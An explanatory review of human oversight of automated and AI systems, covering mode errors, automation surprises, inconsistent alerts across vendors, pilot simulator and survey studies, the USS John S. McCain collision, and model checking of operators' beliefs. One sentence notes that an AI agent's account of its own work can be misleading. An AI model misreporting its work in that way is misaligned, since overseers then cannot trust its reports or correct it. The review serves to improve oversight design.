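# Human oversight of multiple AI and automated systems: alerts, interface consistency and automation surprise

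## What it takes to oversee several automated systems

Human oversight of automated systems means watching machines or software that carry out tasks by themselves, and stepping in when something goes wrong. A pilot oversees an autopilot, a nurse oversees a row of infusion pumps, and a ship's officer oversees the navigation and engine systems on the bridge. More recently, programmers and office workers have begun to oversee AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that work through many steps of a task without a person directing each one. The operator is the person who watches and can intervene. The developer is the company or body that designs a system and its interface, called the manufacturer if the system is a physical product.

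One operator often has to watch several systems, and these often come from different developers who chose their warnings, settings and labels independently. Researchers in aviation and medicine have studied for decades whether such differences lead operators to make errors and whether shared conventions would help. Research on these questions with AI agents has only started.

### Supervisory control

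Engineers call the operator's role in overseeing automated systems supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy, in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, defined it as starting, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan, in *Automation*, divided the job into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening and learning from experience.

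Heating a greenhouse overnight illustrates the sequence. The grower decides that the plants need 18 degrees (planning) and enters that in the heating controller (programming). She glances at the thermometer during the evening (monitoring). At six in the morning it reads 11. She has to find out whether the boiler failed, a vent stuck open or the thermometer broke (diagnosis), and then she lights the spare heater (intervention). The next winter she checks the vents first (learning). Sheridan's list has no separate step for detection, which here means noticing that 11 is wrong, but it helps to add one because the grower can't diagnose a problem she hasn't noticed.

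*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same loop for AI. The operator monitors, assesses the risk, decides and intervenes, and the effects of the intervention become part of what the operator monitors next.

*The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* describes an operator who works through "a talented assistant" and has to estimate what state the system is in before deciding whether to help. That estimate depends heavily on what the assistant's interface shows. An operator with several systems has to make several such estimates, from displays that may have nothing in common.

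### The basic terms

A *mode* is a state of a system that determines how it behaves and what a given input does. A phone in silent mode, for example, still receives calls but makes no sound. A *mode error* is an action that would be right in the mode the operator believes is active but is wrong in the actual one. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the example of someone who presses the power button on a universal remote to start the DVD player but turns off the television because the remote is in TV mode. Some people get so tired of this that they go back to separate remotes, but then they have to remember the layout of each one.

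*Mode awareness* is the operator's knowledge of which mode is active and what the system will do next. A driver has it if she knows that her adaptive cruise control is on and that the car will speed up again once the lorry in front turns off. *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems* traces mode problems to three sources: the operator misidentifies the current mode, does not understand how the system behaves in it, or cannot predict what comes next. Each of these problems is harder to avoid when there are more modes. Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, describe this burden as a consequence of flexibility, because a system with many ways to do a task requires its supervisor to know more and to keep track of which way it is using.

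An *automation surprise* occurs when a system does something its operator did not expect, or fails to do something the operator did expect. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner might start at three in the morning because someone changed its schedule the previous afternoon. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, trace the problem to an earlier mismatch between what the user thinks the system will do and what it is set up to do. With the vacuum cleaner, the mismatch began when the schedule changed. Users usually discover the mismatch only when the system behaves unexpectedly.

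An *alert* is a signal meant to get the operator's attention, such as the beep of a smoke detector. A *false alarm* is an alert without a real problem, such as when burnt toast sets off the detector. A *miss* is a real problem that the system fails to signal or the operator fails to notice. The system misses a fire if the detector has a flat battery and stays silent, and the operator misses it if the detector sounds while they are home alone with headphones on.

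*Escalation* is when a system hands a decision or control to a person. A self-service till escalates when it locks and calls a member of staff to check a customer's age. The most common form with AI agents is the *approval request*, in which the system pauses until a person allows or refuses a proposed action, as a phone does before giving an app access to the camera.

### When oversight works

An operator can watch a screen all day without reducing any risk. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four conditions for a person to achieve it.

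The operator needs causal power, meaning the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that recommends university applicants, the ability to disregard a recommendation and report the fault may be enough. The operator only appears to have this power if the stop button does not work or if nobody in the workplace acts on the operator's decisions.

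The operator also needs enough knowledge of the situation, though not perfect knowledge, to know what to do and when. Philosophers call this epistemic access. It covers what the system is doing, what state it is in, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would do.

The third condition, self-control, means that the operator can choose a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone watching a fleet of autonomous vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. Finally, the operator needs fitting intentions, meaning that he or she must want to reduce the risk. Employers can undermine this unintentionally. Gaube and colleagues mention productivity targets that reward people for accepting a system's output quickly.

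The four conditions come from conceptual analysis rather than an experiment, and Sterz and colleagues describe their account as one of several possible understandings of effectiveness. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues use the same four conditions in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues build on them. Markus Langer is an author of all three works, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement among independent researchers would be. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports that its own recommendations, which came out of design workshops, also fit the four conditions. It says designers may be unable to stop a person with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though a job that feels meaningful could make good intentions more likely.

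Differences between systems mostly affect the knowledge an operator needs. Gaube and colleagues identify three requirements for successful monitoring: the information has to be available, the operator has to notice it, and the operator has to interpret it correctly. They write that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are "hidden, delayed, or fragmented across systems". An operator overseeing products from several developers can notice a signal and still misinterpret it, because the same signal can mean different things on different systems.

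According to a legal talk summarised by Langer and colleagues, the EU's AI Act divides responsibility for overseeing a high-risk system between its developer and the organisation that uses it. The developer determines suitable oversight measures, and the organisation assigns people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Three developers can each choose measures conscientiously and still arrive at different designs.

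### Three agents on one desk

Suppose Ines runs the office of a small wholesale firm and oversees three AI agents from three developers. One pays invoices, one answers customers' mail and one orders stock. Each has a "review" mode, in which it requests her approval before it pays, sends or orders anything, but the designs otherwise differ.

| | Invoice agent | Mail agent | Stock agent |
|---|---|---|---|
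| What triggers an alert | Any mismatch, even of a cent | A customer who mentions a lawyer | An order that fails |
| Amber light | Needs a person | Busy, nothing to do | Working from old prices |
| "Paused" | All work stops | No new mail, but queued replies still go out | No new orders, but open ones go ahead |
| Mode after a restart | The one last chosen | Drafts only | Automatic |
| Nobody answers a request | Waits indefinitely | Sends the reply after ten minutes | Cancels the order after an hour |

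On Friday, Ines puts all three agents in review mode. They restart over the weekend. On Monday morning, the invoice agent is still in review mode, but the mail agent has been writing drafts that no customer will receive, and the stock agent is buying things without asking her. Ines believes all three are still in review mode. Three amber lights are on, but only one requires her to act today.

An operator sees no alerts from the stock agent and assumes its orders are fine. That assumption would be more reasonable for the invoice agent, which sends an alert for discrepancies as small as a cent. The stock agent sends an alert only when an order fails, so it sends none when it successfully orders ten times too many boxes.

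On Tuesday, with everything back in review mode, she goes into a 90-minute meeting while each agent has a request waiting. When she comes out, a supplier still hasn't been paid, a customer has written confirmation of a refund she would have refused, and the order for Thursday's delivery no longer exists. Pressing "pause" on her way in would not have stopped the refund if the reply was already in the queue.

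No agent malfunctioned, and a sensible developer could defend each default in the table. Ines might have coped well with any one of the three agents alone. Her trouble came from carrying an expectation from one system to the next. This affected her power to intervene as well as her knowledge. She had the authority to refuse the refund for only ten minutes, and nothing on the other two screens would have led her to expect a deadline that short.

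Inconsistent interfaces were already a problem in older systems. *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard, requires automated systems to interact with their users in ways that are highly consistent "within and between systems". Consistency is hard to achieve even within one system. The chapter describes a system whose full service and emergency service had independent interfaces, with different mouse controls and status codes, so users had to learn both. The human factors team recommended identical codes and commands, which a single project could adopt. Consistency between systems requires somebody who can impose a rule on every developer, and Ines's employer cannot do that.

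Common standards also have support outside aviation. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of twelve articles on safety-critical systems, lists standardising alerts across manufacturers among its implications for design. The only study it cites for this varied the sensitivity and level of automation of collision-avoidance systems in vehicles. The study's finding that such differences affect drivers is a reason to try a common standard, but it doesn't show that one would work.

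### Why the evidence comes from cockpits, hospitals and ships

Most of what researchers know about these problems comes from studying people who supervise physical equipment. Automation reached those workplaces early, and mistakes there can be fatal, so someone usually investigates them. Aviation also has trained operators who can repeat the same task in a simulator. Woods and Sarter could draw on conversations with crews, surveys, incident reports and simulator studies, and compare the findings. The evidence on AI agents is newer and much more limited.

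There is some reason to think the older findings also apply to AI. Woods and Sarter saw the same patterns in pilots and in physicians using computer-based critical care equipment, which suggests the patterns are not limited to aircraft. In their account, the risk of an automation surprise is greatest when a system acts without an immediately preceding instruction, the user has gaps in their understanding of how it works, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing and will do, all together. These conditions could describe an AI agent at least as well as an autopilot, though this is an argument by analogy, if a fairly close one. At the 2025 seminar, Tim Miller and Liz Sonenberg similarly argued that many of the supposedly new problems of overseeing AI are "not so new at all".

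Some of the difficulties of overseeing AI agents are new, or at least much larger than with earlier automation. An autopilot may have many modes, but the set is fixed. AI agents are flexible by design, so nobody can list all their possible sequences of actions, or all their failures, in advance, as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. Agents also produce intermediate steps faster than a person can meaningfully review them, and an agent's account of its own work can be misleading. Supervision has always relied on the operator recognising when a system is outside the range in which it is competent. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) notes that this gets harder when the system's behaviour shifts over time or when the range of possible outputs is very large.

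An operator of AI agents cannot check everything and has to choose what to look at. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight of many agents as the allocation of scarce attention, with escalation as a main mechanism. Oversight then depends heavily on how well escalations work, and they compete for the same attention. One person can watch only a limited number of systems, and people who face a stream of approval requests stop reading them closely, a pattern known as approval fatigue.

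The older evidence should therefore apply most directly to the parts of an AI agent that a developer specifies in advance, such as the list of modes, the rule for alerts, the colours and what happens when nobody answers. It is a weaker guide to what the agent does within a mode. A pilot who knows which mode the autopilot is in, and understands that mode, can predict fairly well what the aircraft will do next. When Ines knows that the stock agent is in automatic mode, she knows that it will order without asking her, but she still has to find out what it will order.

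## How mode logic produces automation surprises

Pilots sometimes mistake which mode an automated system is in, even on aircraft they have flown for years, although the modes are fixed and documented. Much of this confusion comes from the system's mode logic, the rules that determine when it switches from one mode to another.

An airliner's automation controls engine thrust, direction and vertical path separately, each with its own modes. AeroSafety World (2008) quotes a 2004 report in which Boeing researchers put the total at about 25 modes on a typical aircraft. Pilots can program a whole route into the flight management system, a computer that then flies it, or set a heading, speed or altitude directly on a panel below the windscreen. Most flights use both methods.

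### How the mode and the operator's belief come apart

Some modes change without a command. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) explains how one such change surprised Asaf Degani in his own car. He was driving in slow traffic on a rainy night and set the cruise control to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator, drove at 60 for about ten miles and forgot about the cruise control. On the exit ramp he took his foot off the pedal and expected to coast. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control came back on and the car accelerated into the junction, which was empty.

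The system could be on with no speed set, or on with a speed set and the driver's foot overriding it. The switches looked the same in both states, and the car had no indicator light. If the driver lifted his foot, the car would keep slowing in the first state but would slow to 40 and hold that speed in the second. Andre and Degani point out that even a driver who understood the design perfectly could not have known which would happen unless he remembered what he had pressed ten miles earlier. Ines faced a similar problem when the stock agent restarted in automatic mode over her weekend.

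Aircraft often change modes by themselves, and usually the pilots want them to. An autopilot that is climbing to an assigned altitude switches to a capture mode shortly before it arrives, so that it levels off smoothly. The height at which capture begins varies from flight to flight with the aircraft's speed and rate of climb. *Understanding Pilots' Explanations of Automation Surprises* (Mauro, Loukopoulou and Trippe) describes how this can go wrong when air traffic control assigns a new, lower altitude just after capture has begun. The pilot dials it in, but the autopilot no longer accepts new altitudes, and the aircraft keeps climbing.

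A pilot can also *arm* a mode, which means selecting it now to engage later, when some condition is met. To line up with a runway, for example, the pilot arms the mode that follows the localizer, a radio beam along the runway's centreline, and the aircraft stays on its old heading until it meets the beam. Until then, the pilot has to remember both modes and the condition that triggers the switch. Sometimes the crew can't see the condition, as in an example from Mauro and colleagues. A pilot selects a turn immediately after takeoff to avoid a hill, but the aircraft continues straight ahead because the automation holds the runway's direction up to a certain height. Most aircraft neither display that height nor let the crew change it.

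Some controls do different things in different modes. On some aircraft, one knob sets either the angle of a descent or its rate. A pilot who wants to descend at 3.3 degrees but has the wrong mode may get 3,300 feet per minute. At a ground speed of 160 knots, 3.3 degrees is about 930 feet per minute, so the aircraft descends three and a half times as fast as intended. Investigators have found or suspected this mistake in several incidents, and the crews took a long time to recognise it. A subtler example is the altitude knob in Airbus cockpits, which the pilot pushes to hand the climb to the flight management system and pulls to climb under the panel's settings. Pushing it won't start the climb if the pilot is steering by a heading set on the panel, because the system manages the climb only when it also manages the route.

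The main flight display shows the current modes as short labels and draws a green box around a new label for a few seconds, but according to the Boeing researchers, pilots still fail to detect 30 to 40 percent of the changes. The layout may be one reason. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk about Boeing's research on the problem, Mumaw (2000) noted that the buttons for selecting modes are on one panel and the labels on another, so a pilot can press a button without checking how the aircraft responded. Pilots also miss changes when they are distracted. An AeroSafety World (2010) account of Hemant Bhana's survey of pilots at a US airline describes crews who reprogram the flight management system after a late change of runway and do not notice that the descent mode has changed too.

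Crews who miss the label usually find out from the aircraft's behaviour. In Woods and Sarter's account, they notice when it flies past the point where it should have started down, or through the altitude where it should have levelled off. By then they may have little time to recover.

### What pilots did in simulators

Nadine Sarter and David Woods first collected pilots' accounts of such problems and watched pilots train on a new aircraft. For a study published in 1994, they then built a simulated flight around the difficulties they had found. Twenty airline pilots flew it, one at a time, on a Boeing 737-300 training device. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. The flight, from Los Angeles to San Francisco, took about an hour. An instructor acted as the second pilot, and an observer recorded what the pilots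 did and asked them questions during the flight.

Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had any difficulty with the routine tasks of changing a route, setting up a holding pattern or installing an approach. They did much worse in unusual situations, most clearly in an aborted takeoff. During takeoff the autothrottle, which controls engine power, moves the throttle levers forward. Until the aircraft reaches 64 knots, when the autothrottle releases the levers, it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back. A pilot who aborts at 40 knots therefore has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Sixteen of the 20 described a procedure that left out this step. The other four disconnected the autothrottle at once, but one of them thought this was simply standard procedure.

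The pilots also had trouble predicting the automation. Only five expected both of the main mode labels that appear during takeoff, and only five knew at what height the go-around mode, which takes the aircraft back up from an abandoned landing, becomes available. Three could name all three ways to leave the approach mode once the aircraft had locked on to the runway's radio beams, and seven could name none. Eight engaged the approach mode without first setting a lower altitude and were surprised when the aircraft did not start descending.

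Late in the flight the experimenters switched off the glideslope, the beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. On the simulated aircraft's main display, the only sign was that the indicator and guidance bars vanished. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. People are bad at noticing that something has disappeared, and Sarter and Woods suggested that designers should not rely on an absence to signal a fault.

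Experience helped with some of this. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target and then forgot to activate the mode that would use it, nine omissions in all. Two of the 14 experienced pilots did so, once each. But the two groups differed markedly on only three of the scenario's tasks. The study has obvious limits: it used volunteers and one type of aircraft, and for the aborted takeoff the pilots described what they would do instead of doing it. A pilot who forgets a step when talking might remember it when the levers start moving under his hand. (Two of them said they would have held the levers back.)

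The later experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) was better able to separate what pilots saw from what they knew about the automation. It again used 20 pilots, ten captains and ten first officers from two US airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400. They flew for an hour from San Francisco to Los Angeles in a simulator that tracked their eyes, then took a test of how they thought the automation worked. During the flight, the experimenters changed the runway and the altitude limits, took the aircraft off its programmed path, and three times displayed a false mode label.

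Pilots looked at basic flight information, such as speed and altitude, far more than at the mode labels. They often failed to check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed changes the system had made by itself. The most instructive event involved two similar labels, VNAV PTH and VNAV ALT. In VNAV PTH, the 747-400 follows its programmed path and starts its descent at the calculated point, but in VNAV ALT it holds its altitude. The experimenters put the aircraft in VNAV ALT during the cruise. Mumaw and Billman's *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness* reports that four of the 20 pilots made sure they had the right mode before the descent point. Nine of the other 16 looked at the VNAV ALT label but did nothing about it. Many of those who flew past the point said they did not understand why the aircraft had not descended.

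A brighter label or a longer-lasting green box might have helped a pilot who never looked, but it would probably have done little for those nine, who had the information in front of them and either did not register it or did not know what it implied. This matters for any proposal to standardise displays, because people still have to understand what a common label means.

The experiment probably overstates how often pilots miss things in service. Real instruments almost never display a false mode label, so pilots have little reason to look out for one. An experimenter also sat in the second pilot's seat, where an airliner would normally have a colleague who might catch the error. The results agree with Boeing's figure of 30 to 40 percent, but Boeing helped run the experiment, so the two may not be independent.

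Nobody seems to have repeated either study exactly. Mauro and colleagues came closest to a test on a larger sample. They asked 202 airline pilots to explain in writing why a correctly working system had done something unexpected, and could use 178 of the questionnaires. All the pilots got the scenario with the hill, and each of the other scenarios went to half of them.

| What the aircraft did | Pilots whose explanations were all acceptable |
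|---|---|
| Flew through the localizer after a sharp turn | 74 of 89 (83%) |
| Kept climbing after a new altitude was set | 44 of 89 (49%) |
| Flew straight ahead after takeoff despite a selected turn | 86 of 178 (48%) |
| Did not join the approach to a new runway | 26 of 89 (29%) |
| Missed the altitude limits on a programmed descent | 19 of 89 (21%) |

Pilots did best where the same difficulty arises in flying by hand, because an aircraft that comes in too fast and at too sharp an angle will overshoot the beam either way. They did worst where the answer depended on calculations inside the flight management system that the displays do not show. Experience made no measurable difference, although the captains averaged about 9,400 hours in automated aircraft and the first officers about 2,100. Some pilots may have been explaining an aircraft type they did not fly, since they were instructed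 to answer whether or not the scenario applied to theirs. Even so, pilots evidently do not learn rules that the displays never show them, despite thousands of hours of practice.

### How often it happens on real flights

Simulator studies can show that pilots are vulnerable to automation surprises, but the experimenters control how often the situations that cause them occur. Estimating a rate for ordinary flying requires asking pilots about their work. De Boer and Hurts, in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each has about three automation surprises a year. The typical respondent flew 28 flights a month, which makes the rate very roughly one surprise per hundred flights. Nine in ten surprises did not put the aircraft in an undesired state, and one respondent reported damage. The estimate relies on pilots' memory and includes only the surprises they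 noticed.

Incident reports describe the more serious cases. In *Understanding Automation Surprise*, Trippe and Mauro (2015) reviewed reports that US airline crews had filed with a national safety database in 2012 and found 234 in which the automation had surprised the pilots. In 149 of them (64 percent), the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. The surprise itself was an unexpected mode change in only ten. That fits Woods and Sarter's observation that crews detect the consequence of a mode change and not the mode label. More than half of the events happened during arrival and approach, when controllers issue many instructions and pilots reprogram the system in a hurry. Only 13 percent happened during cruise.

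Trippe and Mauro could identify a trigger in 213 cases, and in 140 of these it was something the pilots had done. Only 28 percent of these pilot errors had no outside prompt. In 73 of the 140, the pilots were trying to comply with an instruction from air traffic control, and in another fifth they were dealing with an equipment problem.

The two sources differ on who notices the problem. Controllers noticed it before the crew or at the same time in a fifth of the US reports, and in 69 percent of the US reports where the aircraft went off course. No pilot in the Dutch survey credited a controller with noticing. The difference probably comes from how the cases were collected. US pilots get some protection from penalties by reporting an incident, so they have a good reason to file a report when a controller has seen the deviation. The Dutch questionnaire asked pilots about the last time they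 had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and a pilot who says that has usually noticed the problem without being told.

### The collision of the USS John S. McCain

The destroyer USS John S. McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore early on 21 August 2017. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured. The US Navy published its findings that November, and the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigation agency, published its own in 2019. According to both reports, the crew believed the ship had lost steering, but the steering worked throughout.

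The ship was overtaking the tanker in a crowded shipping lane. At 5:19 the captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to keep course while also controlling the speed. He ordered the helmsman to keep steering and a second sailor at the next station, the lee helm, to take over the throttles. The control system had touchscreens and could assign steering and thrust to different stations. The crew unknowingly transferred the steering to the lee helm as well. The steering was in a backup manual mode, which let one station take control without the other's agreement.

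The helmsman turned his wheel, nothing happened, and he reported a loss of steering. He had been holding a few degrees of right rudder to stay on course. The transfer moved the rudder to the centre, so the ship began to drift left.

A second mode made the turn worse. The system could link the throttles for the two propeller shafts, so that one movement changed both, but at this moment they were separate. When the captain ordered the ship to slow down, the lee helmsman slowed only the left shaft. The right one kept driving at the old speed for more than a minute and pushed the bow further left, towards the tanker. The crew regained control of the steering from a station at the stern about three minutes after the helmsman's report, too late to avoid the tanker.

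The case shows most of what the cockpit studies found. Control moved without the knowledge of the person who had been using it. The same throttle movement had different effects depending on whether the shafts were linked. The crew learned of the change from the ship's behaviour and misread it. They reasonably concluded from the dead wheel that they had lost steering, so they looked for a mechanical fault. The Navy added that several sailors on the bridge were on loan from a cruiser with a significantly different steering system and had not had adequate training on this one.

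The Safety Board named the probable cause as the Navy's weak oversight, which had led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures on the bridge. It listed the backup manual mode as a contributing factor and found that the touchscreen design had made the operators' errors more likely. It also listed the bridge team's "loss of situation awareness", meaning they no longer understood what was happening around them. Researchers have long disputed whether such a phrase explains anything.

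### Does "lost awareness" explain anything?

In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that labels such as "loss of situation awareness" and "complacency" often don't explain why a crew missed something important. Investigators infer the lost awareness or complacency from the crew's failure to notice, then cite it as the cause of that failure. Dekker and Hollnagel said this swaps one label for another, whereas a real explanation would break the failure down into more specific processes that someone could check. They also objected that such accounts can't be refuted, since every accident with a missed cue confirms them, and that researchers carry the labels too freely from one setting to another.

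In 2008, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied by defending situation awareness, mental workload and trust in automation as scientific constructs supported by a large body of experiments. Researchers can measure each in several ways, including behaviour, questionnaires and physiological signals. Most importantly, they distinguished awareness from performance. An operator may understand a situation perfectly and still choose badly or act too slowly, while another may do the right thing without understanding the situation. If awareness and good performance can each occur without the other, evidence could refute a claim such as "she failed because she was unaware".

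Both sides have a good point, and how far each applies to a given case depends on whether anyone measured awareness separately from the outcome. After an accident, investigators usually infer awareness from the outcome, which makes the charge of circularity a strong one. Saying that the McCain's bridge team lost awareness adds little to the finding that they did not know who had the steering. The charge is much weaker against the 747-400 experiment, because the researchers separately recorded where pilots looked, what they knew and what they did. They could therefore tell a pilot who never saw the label from one who saw it and did nothing.

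De Boer and Dekker (2017), in *Models of Automation Surprise*, used the Dutch survey to compare two accounts of automation surprise. In the first, by Parasuraman and Manzey, operators come to trust automation too much and their attention drifts away from it. In the second, by Rankin, Woltjer and Field, people fit what they see into their current understanding until the mismatch becomes too large, and then revise that understanding. De Boer and Dekker reasoned that if the first account is right, trust should drop after a surprise, an alert or a colleague should reveal the surprise, and overtrust should be a common cause. If the second is right, trust should change little, pilots should discover the surprise on their own, and lack of knowledge should be the usual cause.

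Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59 percent reported no loss of trust. Among the 176 who said how they discovered it, 89 percent noticed it themselves, 7 percent credited an alert and 5 percent a colleague. De Boer and Dekker concluded that the second account fits better on all three predictions.

The evidence on causes is weaker than that suggests. Pilots could tick several causes, and 63 percent ticked a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker count this as a lack of understanding because aircraft systems are very reliable. That may well be right, but the pilots did not say it, and only 19 percent ticked a lack of knowledge. The figures of 12 percent for overtrust and 8 percent for lost situation awareness are shares of all 315 reasons given, equivalent to 21 and 14 percent of the 180 events. The 63 percent must be a share of events, because 63 percent of the reasons would be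 more malfunctions than there were events. If the 19 percent is also a share of events, pilots blamed overtrust slightly more often than lack of knowledge, which is the reverse of the argument.

Another difficulty with asking people whether they were complacent is that complacent people are poor judges of it. Dekker, who co-wrote the comparison but not the original survey, had been arguing against complacency as an explanation since at least 2004. The survey is useful evidence that surprises seldom destroy pilots' trust, but much weaker evidence for choosing between the two accounts.

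### How to measure mode awareness

Mode confusion has returned as a problem with cars that partly drive themselves. Some new cars offer one mode that assists the driver, who must keep watching the road, and another that drives for a while and lets the driver do something else. Researchers want to measure whether drivers can tell which mode is active. Most infer this from behaviour. They treat a driver who behaves suitably for the active mode as aware of it, and one who doesn't as confused.

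Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, argue that neither good nor bad behaviour is a safe basis for inferring whether a driver understands which mode the car is in. For example, a driver who answers a text in assisted mode may believe that the car is driving itself, or she may know that it isn't and text anyway.

| | Watches the road | Sends a text |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that the car only assists | Mode awareness | A deliberate risk |
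| Believes that the car is driving itself | Luck, or a nudge from the display | Mode error |

Researchers who record only behaviour can distinguish the columns but not the rows, and the rows need different remedies. A clearer display could help a driver who is mistaken about the mode, but a driver who deliberately takes a risk already knows what it would show.

Plum and Shi also cite a distinction between knowing what a car's modes do in general and knowing which one is active now. A driver can know what the modes do without knowing which one is active. They recommend combining several measures and ruling out other explanations, such as workload, distraction or tolerance for risk. Their paper makes an argument about method and presents no new data, so it doesn't show how often each cell of the table occurs. If deliberate risk-taking is rare, the usual inference would be too crude but not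 badly wrong.

Eye tracking helps only in part. Mumaw and Billman list ways that gaze can mislead. Pilots can daydream while looking at an instrument, and they can notice movement in their peripheral vision without looking directly at it. They can also look at a setting and see what they expect, as when a visual check before Spanair flight 5022 took off failed to reveal that the flaps were set incorrectly. There is also no single correct gaze pattern to compare pilots against. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues found that the pilots who succeeded at a set of challenges appeared to shift their gaze to whichever display the task required.

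Mumaw and Billman suggest that the right control action may be the gold standard, because a pilot who acts correctly has probably noticed, understood and looked ahead. Plum and Shi's lower left cell is the exception, where a pilot acts correctly without doing all three. Mumaw and Billman allow for this, and advise researchers to also check the earlier steps by asking pilots to say aloud what they notice or testing what they think a mode does.

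Few studies have followed people long enough to show how this works in daily use. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers and found only one long-term study outside the laboratory, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. Most of the rest used simulators. They also found no common vocabulary for modes. Cars display words such as "assist" and "auto", while robots may be in a "supervised", a "supervisory" or an "autonomous" mode. An operator of two such systems may assume that "automatic" means the same thing in both, and so be right about whether it is on in one system and wrong about the other.

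## Checking a system's modes against what operators expect

An automation surprise can leave an operator little time to recover, but a designer who knows the mode logic can look for possible surprises before anyone uses the system. The designer writes one description of how the system changes state and another of how the operator thinks it does. A program then runs the two side by side on every possible sequence of inputs and reports where they differ.

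Computer scientists call this kind of search model checking. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) explained how to apply it to operators' expectations, with the kind of software engineers already used to check hardware designs. Each description is a state machine, with a list of states, a starting state and rules for what each event does in each state. An event can be a button press or something that happens without the operator, such as a timer running out. The designer also decides which pairs of actual and believed states count as agreement.

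The program applies every event to the starting pair and records any new pairs that result. It does the same with each new pair until no more appear. If the system has *m* states and the belief has *n*, there are at most *m* × *n* pairs, so the search always ends. When the program reaches a disagreeing pair, it prints the steps that led to it.

### One belief and two PAUSE buttons

Suppose two products each have a PAUSE and a RESUME button, and both show "Paused" after someone presses PAUSE. Product A stops at once and stays stopped until someone presses RESUME. Product B finishes its current task, stops, and starts again by itself ten minutes later. B's label depends only on the last button pressed, so it still reads "Paused" after the restart.

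The operator's belief has two states, running and paused. PAUSE changes it from running to paused, RESUME changes it back, and nothing else affects it. The belief matches the product if the operator thinks it is running when it is working, and paused when it is not.

Product A has two states, working and stopped, and the operator can believe it is running or paused, which makes four pairs of state and belief. The search reaches only two of them (working and believed running, stopped and believed paused), and in both the belief matches the state. Product B can also be finishing a task, so it has three states and six pairs, of which the search reaches four.

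| Latest event | What product B is doing | What the operator believes | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, or RESUME | Working | Running | Yes |
| PAUSE | Finishing its task | Paused | No |
| The task ends | Stopped, timer running | Paused | Yes |
| Ten minutes pass | Working | Paused | No |

Each disagreement needs its own change to the display. If B showed "Finishing task" until it stopped, an operator who read the label would know that work was still going on. If the label changed to "Running" at the restart, an operator who was looking would know that B had restarted. An operator who had gone to a meeting would need the information earlier, such as from a label reading "Paused until 10:40". Two states would then no longer be enough to describe her belief, because she would have to distinguish a pause that ends by itself from one that doesn't.

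The operator's belief is right for product A, and someone who used only product B would probably learn how B works. The error arises because both products use the same word for different logic. The method can find such cases systematically. Rushby suggests checking pilots' mental model of one aircraft, such as the Airbus A320, against another aircraft, such as the A340, to find what pilots who change aircraft need to learn.

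### The captain who thought the autopilot had not armed

Rushby's main example came from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet when air traffic control cleared them to climb to 5,000. The captain set the new altitude, which armed the autopilot's altitude capture, the function that would end the climb there. Just above 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to the mode that levels the aircraft off, which disarmed the capture. A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the wheel that sets the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling mode, and because the capture was no longer armed, the autopilot would not stop the climb at 5,000 feet.

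The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet at about 4,000 feet per minute. The captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," although the altitude capture had armed, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. The only sign that nothing now limited the climb was that the letters ALT had disappeared from a small window on the display.

Rushby reduced the autopilot to two variables: which of four vertical modes was active, and whether the capture was armed. He left out the actual altitude, speed and rate of climb. For the pilot, he assumed the simple belief that the capture, once armed, stays armed until the aircraft reaches its altitude or the pilot turns it off. The two agreed if the pilot believed the capture was on exactly when

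capture armed OR mode = levelling off

was true of the autopilot. In 0.24 seconds on an ordinary computer of the time, the program found a sequence of three events that broke this rule: arm the capture, come near the altitude, select a rate of climb. That is what the captain had done.

Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already found the same flaw by examining a formal description by hand. They proposed keeping the capture armed until the aircraft reached its altitude. When Rushby put their repair into his model, the program found a new surprise. Pressing the button that holds the current altitude now disarmed the capture, although the pilot would think it was still on. After he undid that part of the repair, the program found that if the pilot pressed the capture button again while the aircraft was levelling off, the capture would switch off but the aircraft would level off anyway. Rushby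 made the button do nothing at that stage, and the search then covered all seven reachable states without finding a disagreement.

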